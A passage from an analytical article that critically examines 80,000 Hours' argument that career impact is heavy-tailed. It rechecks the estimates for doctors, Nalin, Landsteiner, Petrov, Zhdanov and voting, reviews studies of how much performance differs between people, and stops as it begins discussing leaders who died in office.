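# "Can one person make a difference?": 80,000 Hours' argument that career impact is heavy-tailed

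## The chapter's argument and its estimates of lives saved

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that researches how people can do good with their careers and advises them on it. Its name is the number of hours in a typical career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd, its president, co-founded it as a student society in Oxford in 2011. It now has over fifty staff and four million readers a year, according to Penguin Random House's page for the book *80,000 Hours*. 80,000 Hours reports that, in surveys, more people name it than any other single source as their way into effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument.

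Its best-known text is a career guide, which was self-published as a book in 2017 and reached about 60,000 readers. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours (2023) relaunched the guide in a second edition with more advice on avoiding harm. Todd then revised it again for Penguin Random House, which published it in May 2026. *I'm publishing a book* lists three new chapters and "major edits".

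The second chapter, 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, has kept almost the same core argument across editions, though some of its facts have changed. Todd defines a person's impact as the number of people whose lives they improve, times the size of the improvement, times how long it lasts. "People" includes animals and, if they ever exist, digital minds that can feel. A stricter definition in the notes is promoting total *expected* wellbeing, impartially and over the long term, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. In the 2026 text, Todd asks readers to uphold good character and respect for other people's rights as well as impact.

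An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Todd's example, a 90% chance of helping 100 people is worth roughly the same as helping 90 people for certain.

The argument then goes like this:

1. Typical careers, including ones that people choose in order to help others, do a modest amount of good. A doctor in a rich country saves about three lives.
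2. A few careers have done enormously more. Todd's examples run from half a million lives to a billion.
3. Luck explains part of this but not all of it. The people in the examples had put themselves where a large effect was possible.
4. So readers should ask which of their options might make the most difference, since even a small rise in the chance of a very high-impact career is worth a lot.

Steps 1 and 2 describe a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. Height, by contrast, is thin-tailed, so the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand accounts for almost none of the crowd's combined height. If the good that careers do were distributed like height, the choice between respectable careers would matter much less.

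But steps 1 and 2 are about ex post impact, which is measured after the fact and includes luck. Someone choosing a job needs to know about ex ante impact, which is what they could predict beforehand. Todd needs step 3 to get from ex post to ex ante impact, but he gives it three sentences and spends most of the chapter on the estimates.

### The doctor's three lives

The doctor estimate comes from Greg Lewis, an early reader of 80,000 Hours who left clinical medicine and ended up in biosecurity. It is an estimate of counterfactual impact: the difference between what happens and what would have happened had the person acted otherwise. The chapter has four reasons why the number is low:

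- Medicine as a whole has added only a couple of years to life expectancy. Better nutrition, sanitation and wealth did most of the work.
- Doctors share the credit with nurses, hospital staff, drugs and equipment.
- Rich countries already have enough doctors for the crucial procedures, so an extra doctor mostly adds less valuable ones.
- Somebody else would have taken the place at medical school, so a new entrant changes the average skill of doctors more than their number.

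The last of these is an addition; 80,000 Hours listed only the other three in 2023.

Lewis's own calculation, in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, doesn't quite match the chapter's. He starts from an older estimate that medical care gave each person about five extra years of life and relieved another five years of poor health. He counts a year of relief as a quarter of a healthy year, which makes 6.25 healthy years per person. The UK has about three doctors per 1,000 people, so this comes to roughly 2,100 healthy years per doctor. At the chapter's rate of 30 healthy years to one "life saved", that is about 70 lives.

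That figure is an average over all doctors, and the person deciding whether to become one needs the effect of one more. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Lewis therefore fits a curve to data from many countries, with doctors per person on one axis and ill health on the other. At 300 doctors per 100,000 people, the curve gives 26,678 lost healthy years per 100,000 people annually; at 301 it gives 26,673. Five healthy years a year over a 40-year career is 200, or about seven lives. (His note prints the curve as 50,000 / (8.96 + doctors) + 25,060, which does not produce those figures. A numerator of 500,000 does.)

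Richer countries have more doctors and are also healthier for other reasons. When Lewis controls for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the estimated effect of an extra doctor halves to about 2.5 healthy years of life per year of work, or 100 per career. The estimate of three lives saved comes from this figure. With these controls, the association is not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with an extra doctor having no effect.

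Todd presents the 100 years as Lewis's estimate after combining all four factors. But Lewis reaches 100 before he corrects for other staff or for the fixed number of medical school places, and he thinks each correction should divide the figure by at least two. That would leave at most 25 healthy years, which is less than one life, though Lewis himself settles on "maybe one or two" lives. The chapter's figure therefore doesn't account for its second and fourth reasons. This error overstates doctors' impact, which works against Todd's argument. An older version of the chapter gave an even higher figure of 140 healthy years, or five lives.

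Where a doctor works affects the estimate more than any of these revisions. Todd estimates that a doctor would save 6 to 30 lives in the countryside of Nigeria or India, which has under 40 doctors for every 100,000 inhabitants. Lewis's raw curve is about 40 times steeper at that density than at the UK's, so Todd has discounted it a good deal, presumably because poverty accounts for much of the slope.

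### Nalin and Landsteiner

Cholera kills by dehydration. By 1968 doctors could prevent these deaths by giving glucose and salt solution through a drip or feeding tube, but many patients had no access to either. David Nalin, an American physiologist working in what is now Bangladesh, showed that patients could drink the solution instead, provided they got the right concentration at the right rate. Nalin (2022) explains in *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera* that the solution needs glucose because cholera patients do not absorb plain salt water, which makes their diarrhoea worse. Glucose helps the gut take up sodium, and water comes with it.

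Todd bases his estimate of the lives Nalin saved on oral rehydration therapy having saved about 50 million lives over 40 years, or 1.25 million a year, and on Nalin having brought it forward by five months. Five-twelfths of 1.25 million is about 520,000, which Todd rounds to 500,000, more than 100,000 times the doctor's three. He calls the five months "just a guess" and says the result could easily be off by an order of magnitude.

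The 50 million figure comes from a website called ScienceHeroes. *The frog skin that saved fifty million lives* (Sachar and Hirschhorn, 2019), by two pioneers of the therapy, similarly estimates upwards of fifty million. Todd supports the figure with the fall in annual child deaths from diarrhoea, from around 5 million to 1.5 million. But sanitation, nutrition and wealth improved over the same decades. Todd gives the doctor less credit because of these factors but makes no such adjustment for Nalin.

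The five-month figure could be too low or too high. According to Nalin's history, 127 years passed between the first correct account of what cholera does to the body, in 1831, and a safe and effective treatment. A field that slow might have taken far longer than five months to develop oral rehydration therapy without him. But in 1962 the physiologist Robert Crane showed that the gut absorbs glucose together with sodium, and others quickly saw the implication. One doctor recalls in *The forgotten pandemic* that his team gave cholera patients glucose and saline to drink during an epidemic soon after Crane's paper, though they never documented the mixture or the results. Nalin was also not the only person working on the therapy. *Oral Rehydration Salts, Cholera, and the Unfinished Urban Health Agenda* (Bollyky, 2022) names Richard Cash as one of two young researchers behind the 1968 work. Dilip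 Mahalanabis, whose career is reviewed in *Dr. Dilip Mahalanabis (1934-2022)*, used the therapy in refugee camps in 1971 and sharply reduced deaths there.

Multiplying five months by the lives saved in an average year also assumes that a five-month delay in the discovery would have delayed the whole worldwide roll-out by five months. If the pace of the roll-out depended mostly on later campaigns and on health systems, countries would have caught up, and most of the extra deaths would have occurred in the first few years, when few people used the treatment.

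Step 2 of the argument holds even if the estimates contain very large errors. Dividing Nalin's figure by 100 would still leave 5,000 lives saved, equivalent to the work of more than 1,600 ordinary doctors.

The estimate for Karl Landsteiner is much shakier. His discovery of blood groups in 1901 explained why transfusions so often killed patients, and it made safe transfusions possible. ScienceHeroes credits him with saving over a billion lives. In a note, Todd treats this as about 10 million a year, guesses that Landsteiner sped up the discovery by two years, and gets 20 million. The chart in the same chapter shows 10 million, and the text doesn't explain the difference.

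ScienceHeroes, the source of the figure, assumes that transfusions save 1.5% of the population every year. Over a 70-year life, that comes to slightly more than one rescue per inhabitant, which can't be right, since most people never come close to needing one. Todd says that he is "a bit sceptical" of these numbers and that his own result is more likely too high than too low. He also raises the more basic problem that ScienceHeroes dates the high-impact years from about 1955, half a century after the discovery. If someone else had found blood groups in 1903, it is hard to see why the transfusions of 1955 would have gone any differently. On the other hand, Todd notes that the discovery probably made other scientific advances possible, which his estimate leaves out.

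### Petrov's billion

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, when early-warning satellites signalled the launch of several American missiles. He correctly judged that the alarm was false. Todd credits him with saving a billion lives, because a nuclear war would have killed around 50 million people at once and billions more through famine, as smoke blocked the sun and crops failed.

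The 2023 text described Petrov refusing to push "the button" and discussed what would have followed if he had "ordered a strike", which he was in no position to do. In the 2026 text his duty is to report an incoming strike, which is closer to the truth, but Todd still writes that protocol called for a return strike on receipt of the report, and that Petrov "didn't report it". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, disagrees that protocol called for a return strike. He also points out that Petrov did report to the command centre above him, telling it that the alarm was false.

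Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, sets out what the procedure required after an alarm:

1. The alarm went to higher command centres and then to the General Staff. Officers there had to validate it, although some kinds of alarm may have gone up automatically.
2. The General Staff set up a conference call with the political and military leadership, probably the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
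3. If they agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command". This made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but it was not a launch order.
4. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide against it.

The September 1983 alarm involved no real missiles, so there would have been no explosions. Ground-based radar would have picked up real missiles within minutes, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that it showed nothing unusual. In an earlier piece for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig was certain that somebody up the chain would have recognised the alarm as false, and that nobody would have launched on satellite data alone. Chatham House describes the danger Petrov averted in similarly limited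 terms, as a possible preliminary command.

There are reasons not to put the risk at zero. Podvig himself writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack. The surviving record consists mostly of memoirs and interviews, the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, and the autumn of 1983 was unusually tense. Even so, 80,000 Hours has been more careful elsewhere than in the guide. Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, adapted the chapter into a script for the video channel Rational Animations, and there he acknowledges that someone else might have called off the launch.

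So the billion needs to be multiplied by the probability that a different report from Petrov would have led to war, which Todd leaves out. If that probability was 1%, Petrov's expected impact was 10 million lives. At 1 in 10,000 it was 100,000, which is less than Nalin's. The two are equal at 1 in 2,000. On Podvig's account, 1% looks high. The chapter's reasoning about medical school places also applies here, because if Petrov had been off duty, the officer replacing him might have made the same decision. If the chance of that was 50%, Petrov's expected impact is halved.

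Todd ranks Petrov far above everyone else, but this ranking depends on the probability that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, which Todd doesn't estimate. Petrov may still belong far above the ordinary doctor, since even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a billion deaths saves a thousand lives in expectation.

### What a small chance is worth

Suppose somebody could give up a career as a doctor for a path with an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of matching Nalin. The new path would save 500,000 / 100,000 = 5 lives in expectation, compared with the doctor's three, even though the person will almost certainly never achieve anything like what Nalin did. This example illustrates step 4 of the argument, and the arithmetic is correct.

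The comparison is also sensitive to errors in its inputs. Todd says that Nalin's 500,000 could be off by a factor of ten. If the true figure is 50,000, the same chance is worth half a life in expectation, far less than the doctor's work. The result is the same if the figure is right but the chance is one in a million. A person choosing on these grounds has to know a tiny probability to well within a factor of ten.

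The chance of a success like Nalin's is hard to estimate from experience. Even a complete record of 100,000 people who took a comparable path would have a 37% probability of containing no such success if the true chance were 1 in 100,000, and a 90% probability if it were one in a million. Finding no successes would therefore barely distinguish the two cases, and nobody has such a record.

Todd's examples don't help here, because he chose them for how they turned out. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), he himself complained that much careers advice is "basically just based on a bunch of stories of successful people". The chapter compares the average doctor with a few of the most extreme cases in history, one of whom, Nalin, was himself a doctor. For somebody choosing a path, the useful comparison would be between the average extra doctor and the average person who went into research on deadly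 diseases, counting everyone who spent a career on it and found nothing.

That leaves judgement about where large effects are likely, and the three cases differ a lot in how well they support relying on it. Nalin's supports it best. Diarrhoea was killing millions of children a year, and a treatment already worked in hospitals but needed equipment that poor areas lacked. Anyone could have seen beforehand that removing this obstacle would be enormously valuable, even if they couldn't have said who would manage it. The problem was also visible in Landsteiner's case, but most of the benefit came decades later and depended on medical systems that nobody could have foreseen in 1901. Todd says of Petrov that someone "high up in the Soviet military" might foreseeably face high-stakes decisions, but Petrov was a lieutenant colonel at a satellite command post, with at least three layers of assessment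 above him. It's also not clear that taking such a post had positive expected value, since an officer in it could wrongly confirm a false alarm.

Lewis avoids most of these difficulties by comparing his own clinical work with his donations. He estimates that his clinical work in his first year as a junior doctor was worth about 0.1 lives. He also donated around £10,000 that year, but he leaves out the half that went to speculative research and counts only the £5,000 (then about $8,000) that went to global health charities. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has more recently estimated that its top recommendations save a life for roughly $5,000, so the £5,000 comes to about 1.6 lives. The gap is about 16-fold rather than a hundred-thousand-fold, but a junior doctor can look up the charities' estimated cost per life before deciding what to do.

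## Studies of how much people differ in performance

Studies of whole groups of people avoid the main weakness of Todd's examples, which is that he chose them because of how they turned out. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reviews this research to see how far differences in performance seen afterwards could have been predicted beforehand. Daniel and Todd describe their review as shallow, and it covers performance in general rather than how much good people do.

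### How heavy is the tail?

Their preferred measure is the top-1% share, the fraction of all output that comes from the best-performing 1% of people. If everybody produced the same amount, the top-1% share would be 1%.

| Quantity | Top-1% share |
|---|---|
| Founder equity in companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations to scientists over a long career | 7.2% |
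| Papers by the same scientists | 4.0% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |

Daniel and Todd's estimate that the top 1% of cooks produce 3.7% of the output looks like a mistake. They assume a normal distribution here, with a standard deviation of 32% of the mean, which gives a share of about 1.85%, half of what they report. In their own table of percentiles, even the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times the median, so the top 1% can't average 3.7 times the mean. The 3.0% they give for low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier, is also double what it should be.

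The error affects one of Daniel and Todd's arguments. Mathematicians usually call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls off more slowly than that of an exponential distribution. By that test, scientists' papers are heavy-tailed and cooks' output isn't, yet their shares in the table are almost the same, so Daniel and Todd conclude that the label can make little practical difference. With the corrected figure, the shares for papers and cooks differ by a factor of two. But the shares for founder equity and papers, which are both heavy-tailed, differ by a factor of twenty, so they are still right that it is more useful to ask how heavy a tail is than whether it is heavy.

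The estimated shares can vary widely with the software used. For authors on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, one standard package fits a curve in which the top 1% account for 46% of all weeks on the list, while another gives 71% from the same data. The shares also depend on who is included in the group. For example, differences among billionaires are larger than differences among people in general.

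Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, studied 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people in research, sport, sales, politics and other occupations. They argue that some tails are much heavier than others because small early differences compound. An American football receiver who has caught a lot of passes gets more passes thrown to him, so he catches more even if he never improves. They found more star performers where past success makes further output easier, where a few people can capture most of the rewards and where workers have autonomy. They found fewer where output has a low ceiling. Performance in more complex jobs fit a power law (a kind of very heavy-tailed curve) better, but they don't report that these jobs had more stars. Daniel and Todd doubt the method, because a tail can be heavy without fitting a power law well.

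### From past results to predictions

A lottery has an extremely heavy tail ex post. Suppose you know how many tickets each person bought. That number correlates with winnings, but each person's *expected* winnings are just proportional to their tickets, so if ticket purchases are thin-tailed, expected winnings are thin-tailed too. Daniel and Todd generalise this. If output Y is the product of something measurable X and an independent unmeasured factor X′, then

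E[Y | X] = X · E[X′]

and the predictions have the same shape as X, however wild X′ is. Finding a trait that correlates with success therefore doesn't establish that expected success is heavy-tailed.

A log-normal distribution makes it possible to put numbers on this. It is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal bell curve, and it tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. Counting each person in proportion to their output shifts the bell curve to the right by σ standard deviations. The top 1% of people start 2.326 standard deviations above the original centre, so their share of output is

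top-1% share = Φ(σ − 2.326)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

If output is log-normal with σ = 2, the top 1% of people produce Φ(−0.326), or 37%, of the total, measured afterward. If a quarter of the variance in log output is predictable beforehand, the predictions have a variance of 1 instead of 4, so their σ is 1. The people with the best 1% of prospects then account for Φ(−1.326), or about 9%, of expected output, which is nine times their proportional share but a quarter of the share measured afterward. With σ = 0.1, the top 1% would account for only 1.3%, even though every log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed by the mathematical definition.

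What makes success predictable also matters. Daniel and Todd point out that if success is pure luck, everyone has the same chance and it might be worth a try. If it depends on something external, such as access to capital, people should get more of it. If it depends on personal traits, they need to find out how they compare with others. A heavy tail alone doesn't show which of these applies.

### Ability and luck in physics

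The best evidence that heavy-tailed output is partly predictable comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in their career, from the first to the last. If chance alone explained citations, though, scientists who wrote equally many papers would have similar records, and they don't. So the model gives each scientist a fixed factor Q:

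citations to a paper after ten years = Q × p

Here p is luck, drawn separately for each paper from a distribution that is the same for all scientists. Q, often called ability, is calculated from the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, so one highly cited paper barely changes it.

Sinatra and colleagues fitted this to 2,887 physicists and got log variances of 0.93 for luck, 0.21 for Q and 0.33 for the number of papers. Putting these into the formula above gives top-1% shares of 8.7% for luck, 3.1% for Q and 4.0% for papers written, which match the figures in the review. For a single paper, Q accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variance in log citations.

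Luck mostly averages out over a career. In Daniel and Todd's simulation, which includes luck, the top 1% receive 7.2% of career citations. Without luck, combining just Q and the number of papers, which are slightly correlated, gives 7.0%. Daniel and Todd write that total citations vary primarily because of Q, but the fitted variances imply that the number of papers matters somewhat more.

So most of the difference between whole careers in this model comes from things that stay fairly stable. It is harder to say how much of that a person could know when choosing a career:

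- Estimating Q to within 10% takes about 20 papers, and the median physicist in the fitted model writes only about 28. The citations also take ten years to come in, so an estimate from someone's first six years of publishing is available after sixteen.
- The 2,887 physicists are about 1% of the 236,884 in the database. Sinatra and colleagues kept only those with at least ten papers and a publishing career of at least 20 years. A student considering physics might well end up among the other 99%.
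- Predictions from the first 20 papers are decent but not great. For 71% of scientists, the h-index (the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each) fell within two standard deviations of the forecast 20 papers later. If the model's error estimates were right, it should be about 95%.

Q may also measure something other than ability. Sinatra and colleagues say that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, found a correlation of only 0.19 between Q and winning a Nobel Prize, and suggests that Q is closer to a talent for marketing. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few scientists win. If 1% of scientists win a prize and the predictor is normally distributed, even a perfect ranking can't get above about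 0.27. *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021) has a better example for Simkin's side in Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't among the 100,000 most-cited scientists.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Olympiad scores are available before people have a track record, since contestants are still at school. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems for up to 42 points in total. Daniel and Todd cite an earlier version of the study, in which each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations.

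Daniel and Todd take this as evidence that expected citations are heavy-tailed. That may be true in the technical sense, but the differences are modest. Ten extra points multiply expected citations by 1.045¹⁰, or about 1.6, and going from zero to a perfect score multiplies them by about 6. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an illustrative figure), σ for predicted citations would be 0.44, and the top 1% would account for about 3% of the total.

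The differences are much larger for the rarest achievements, and when medallists are compared with people outside the Olympiad. Agarwal and Gaule found that a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics department. A follow-up, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), found that one in 56 gold medallists had won a major science prize, at least 70 times the rate among undergraduate alumni of ten leading universities. So people can identify at 18 a group with far better prospects, although nearly all of its members still don't win a major prize.

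Even among these contestants, factors other than talent affected later success. Those from low-income countries went on to receive 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score.

### Tests since the review

Newer studies mostly confirm that performance persists once a career is under way. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) tracked 320,564 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years. Half of those in the top 10% for productivity stayed there at the next career stage, compared with the 10% expected by chance, and moves between the top and the bottom were very rare (1% or less). Kwiek and Roszka (2023), in *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?*, found a similar pattern across academic promotions. Both studies exclude people who quit early.

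*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, reports that regression forecasts of future impact based on the h-index have almost no reliability for people early in their careers. In the wider scientific population, a scientist's biggest hit comes at a random point in their career, but *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that this doesn't hold for academics on the path to tenure.

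*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) is the most direct test outside science and the arts. Ibrahim and Zaki published their analysis plan in advance and measured the impact of open-source software projects by how many other packages came to depend on them. In their main analysis, a stable personal factor accounts for about 25% of the variance in log-scaled impact, not far from the 18% for physics papers or the quarter assumed in the example above.

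Ibrahim and Zaki also separate this stable factor from momentum, where one success helps the next few projects and then wears off. The stable factor explains about a fifth of why impact persists, though the estimate goes as high as 100% in one half of the data when they exclude a period with missing records. If momentum explains most of the persistence, past performance is less useful to a newcomer, who has no momentum yet. They also warn against equating the stable factor with skill, since it includes visibility and position on the platform.

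A comparison of the same contributors before and after generative AI tools arrived found no detectable change beyond the effect of ageing. The estimated shift in the stable factor's share of variance is 3.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval is wide, from −22 to +23, and the data stop in September 2025.

### Is a better fit worth "several times" more?

In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd concludes from the review that in fields like scientific research, going from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th "could mean your expected output is several times higher". He says it could therefore be worth switching paths for a small improvement in fit.

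The review's own numbers don't support this for science. A scientist at the 80th percentile for career citations has 2.1 times the median and one at the 90th has 3.1 times, so the move is worth a factor of 1.5. The log-normal formula gives the other cases:

| Distribution | σ | 80th to 90th percentile | 80th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, the "ability" factor | 0.46 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
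| Papers over a career | 0.57 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Citations over a career | 0.87 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Example above, ex ante | 1 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Example above, ex post | 2 | 2.4 times | 5.0 times |

The figures for papers and citations also describe results after the fact. People choosing a path know only how their prospects rank, not which percentile they'll end up in, and prospects differ less than results do. For prospects at the 95th percentile to be even three times as good as those at the 80th, σ for the predictions would have to be about 1.4, which means the top 1% would account for 17% of total predicted output.

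Start-ups might meet that condition. If founder equity were log-normal, an 80% top-1% share would imply a σ of about 3.2, and if a quarter of the variance were predictable, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile of prospects would multiply expected equity by 3.6. This estimate is very rough, because about three-quarters of founders end up with nothing and a log-normal distribution has no zeros. In science, a gain of 1.5 to 2 times would still be a good reason to care about fit, but it would have to outweigh the downsides of switching, and describing the gain as "several times" makes that look easier than it is.

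### The case for acting as if tails are heavy

Daniel and Todd say that the review left them "a little less confident" that very heavy-tailed ex ante performance is widespread, and that common arguments for it are often too quick. In his summary, Todd says that differences in performance are important but "also often oversold". He and Daniel still guess that heavy-tailed predictions are common for complex work whose results can scale up, but they say this guess rests more on general impressions than on the studies.

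Part of their case is that abilities multiply. If output is the product of intelligence, effort, social skill and so on, it will be heavy-tailed, and if people can estimate many of these in advance, the product of the estimates will be heavy-tailed too. Similarly, if a project has 50 steps that must all go right, someone with a 95% chance at each step succeeds about 15 times as often as someone with a 90% chance. With ten steps, they succeed only about 1.7 times as often.

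The tail gets heavier with more factors and with more variation in each. If each ability has a standard deviation of 15% of its mean, it takes more than 40 independent abilities to reach σ = 1. But abilities tend to be correlated, and if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, about nine are enough. It's also unclear whether abilities multiply at all. Daniel and Todd cite a meta-analysis that favours adding traits, which produces thin tails, but this research mostly covers ordinary jobs.

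Some direct evidence that success can be predicted comes from outside science. A Canadian programme rates inventions for a fee, and many inventors go ahead despite a bad rating, so its forecasts can be checked. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest.

Daniel and Todd also argue that if you don't know whether predicted performance is thin-tailed or heavy-tailed, the average of the two possibilities has a heavy tail. But they add that this uncertainty should move people only part of the way toward the heavy-tailed estimate. Someone who thinks the top 1% are equally likely to produce 9% or 2% of total output should expect roughly 5.5%, assuming that average output is the same in both cases.

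### Popularity and social impact

Most of the heavy-tailed metrics reward popularity. Readers buy books that others are reading, and researchers cite papers that others have cited. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) refers to earlier work on copied misprints, which suggests that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. It also shows that a model based on random copying gives results similar to those of Sinatra and colleagues. A slightly better paper can therefore get many times the citations, though science might have lost only that slight improvement if its author had never written it. Todd concedes that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability isn't, but he thinks scientific productivity probably is, because good research can be used without limit.

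Citations measure social impact even less well, since a highly cited paper may help nobody and an obscure one may lead to a treatment. Which problem someone works on could also matter more than how well they do at it, and studies that compare people within one occupation can't measure that. Social impact could therefore vary much more across careers than citations do. Daniel and Todd leave the question of how much of that extra variation is predictable for further research.

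Counts of citations, sales and papers also can't go below zero, so they don't measure the harm a career can do. When Todd looked at cost-benefit estimates for about 370 US social policies, he found a tail of harmful ones as well.

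## Policy, advocacy and how much credit one person can take

Todd's guide returns to individual cases and rough estimates for government and campaigning, where citation counts don't measure what people achieve. One person's effect in these fields depends heavily on what others do, so each case and estimate rests on an assumption about everyone else involved.

### Zhdanov, Parks and Kelsey

In *Which careers help the most people?*, a later chapter of the 80,000 Hours guide, Todd calls Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist and Soviet deputy health minister, arguably one of the highest-impact people of the twentieth century. In 1958 Zhdanov proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. Todd writes that he "single-handedly lobbied the WHO", and that without him the campaign would have come much later or not at all. Todd gives less credit to Donald Henderson, the American who later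 ran the programme, because he thinks the programme would probably have succeeded without Henderson.

Todd's figures for smallpox deaths allow a rough estimate of Zhdanov's impact, which Todd doesn't quantify himself. He assumes 5 million deaths a year until 1950, falling in a straight line to zero in 1977, which makes over 300 million for the century. By that estimate, about 3.5 million people died in 1958. If a delay to the campaign had kept deaths at that level for one more year, about 3.5 million more people would have died. Even a two-month delay would have added more deaths than the 500,000 that Todd credits Nalin with preventing.

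This is probably too generous, because the line starts falling eight years before Zhdanov's proposal. Countries were already vaccinating, and deaths would have kept falling to some extent without a WHO campaign. Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first director-general, had already proposed eradication in 1953, but the member states turned it down. So the idea might well have come back without Zhdanov, though it needed resources as well as a good argument. Zhdanov spoke for a superpower that was offering to donate millions of doses of vaccine, and another Soviet official might have made the same offer. Todd considers what would have happened with someone else in Henderson's place, but he doesn't do the same for Zhdanov.

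The Rosa Parks example has a similar problem. Todd writes that her refusal to give up her bus seat to a white man sparked a protest that led to a Supreme Court ruling against segregated buses, and he does mention the organising behind it. But police in the same city had arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for the same refusal nine months earlier, and the plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case were Colvin and three other women, not Parks. The ruling might have come without Parks, although the protest might not have.

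There is better evidence for Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration who in 1960 refused to approve thalidomide without more testing. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide but in only 17 in the US. Dozens of other countries allowed its sale, which suggests what might have happened in the US under a less stubborn reviewer. Kelsey was partly lucky, since thalidomide was her first assignment, a month into the job. But it was predictable that a drug reviewer would sometimes face a decision like this.

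Todd also makes a more general case for government careers by dividing the US federal budget by the number of people who might influence it. This gives $700,000 a year for each of 2.3 million federal employees, $142 million for each of 12,000 senior officials and $425 million for each of 4,000 political appointees. Multiplying each figure by the number of people gives $1.6 or $1.7 trillion, so Todd has divided roughly the same money three times. The last figure is only right if political appointees alone decide how to spend all of it.

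### What a vote is worth

Todd's most careful estimate outside research is about voting. In 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact*, he says that a voter in a contested state has between a 1-in-10-million and a 1-in-a-million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If one candidate would spend an extra 0.2% of GDP on foreign aid, or about $187 billion over four years, then a 1-in-a-million chance of electing them is worth an expected $187,000 in extra aid, for perhaps an hour's effort.

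That uses the top of his range, and the bottom gives $18,700. 80,000 Hours' longer analysis, *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, draws on models by the statistician Andrew Gelman. The highest probability it reports is about 1 in 3 million, for small, evenly split states such as New Mexico in 2000. At that probability, the vote would be worth $62,000. The probability is closer to 1 in 10 million in a wider group of contested states, and effectively zero in a safe state like California.

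The probability already accounts for the other voters, since the models simulate how they might vote. The value of winning is less certain. Todd assumes that the president can get the extra aid through Congress. The voter also has to pick the better candidate, even though about half of the other voters disagree. Someone who is 75% likely to be right has a 25% chance of doing equal harm, so their vote is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 times as much as one that is certain to be right. 80,000 Hours replies that many voters know little about policy or aren't trying to work out what is best for the world, so a reader who does some research can expect to do better than chance.

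The two texts also treat smaller countries differently. Todd says that a vote there has about the same expected influence, because the budget is smaller but each vote is more likely to be decisive. This is true if the chance of a decisive vote is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. *Casting the decisive vote* supports something close to this, arguing that the chance can't be much lower than 1/n unless the result is a foregone conclusion. But in the longer analysis, the chance falls with the square root of n, as it would if every voter tossed a fair coin. In that case, a voter in a country with a tenth of the voters and a tenth of the budget would have only about a third of the influence. The coin-toss model would also give an American voter a 1-in-29,000 chance of deciding a national popular vote, at least a hundred times Gelman's figures, so Todd's version is more plausible.

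The calculation has the same form as the one for a small chance of matching Nalin, but here polls narrow the probability down to within about a factor of ten, which makes the calculation much more useful for a decision. It isn't evidence that some people are far more capable of doing good than others, because the chance varies enormously by state and is the same for everybody in a given state.

Todd thinks the same reasoning applies to other advocacy, such as petitioning a representative, but there is no comparable model for that. *Writing Your Representatives* describes two randomised experiments on how state legislators in Michigan and New Hampshire voted, and finds the observational evidence mixed. Each member of Congress represents many more people, so one letter may count for less. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* suggests that readers who might run for office have "a good chance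 of being a better elected official" than whoever they would replace. The case for running depends heavily on this.

### When leaders and scientists die

Unexpected deaths help test how much one person matters, because they remove somebody for reasons unrelated to how things were going. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They asked whether economic growth changed more around these deaths than it usually does between periods.

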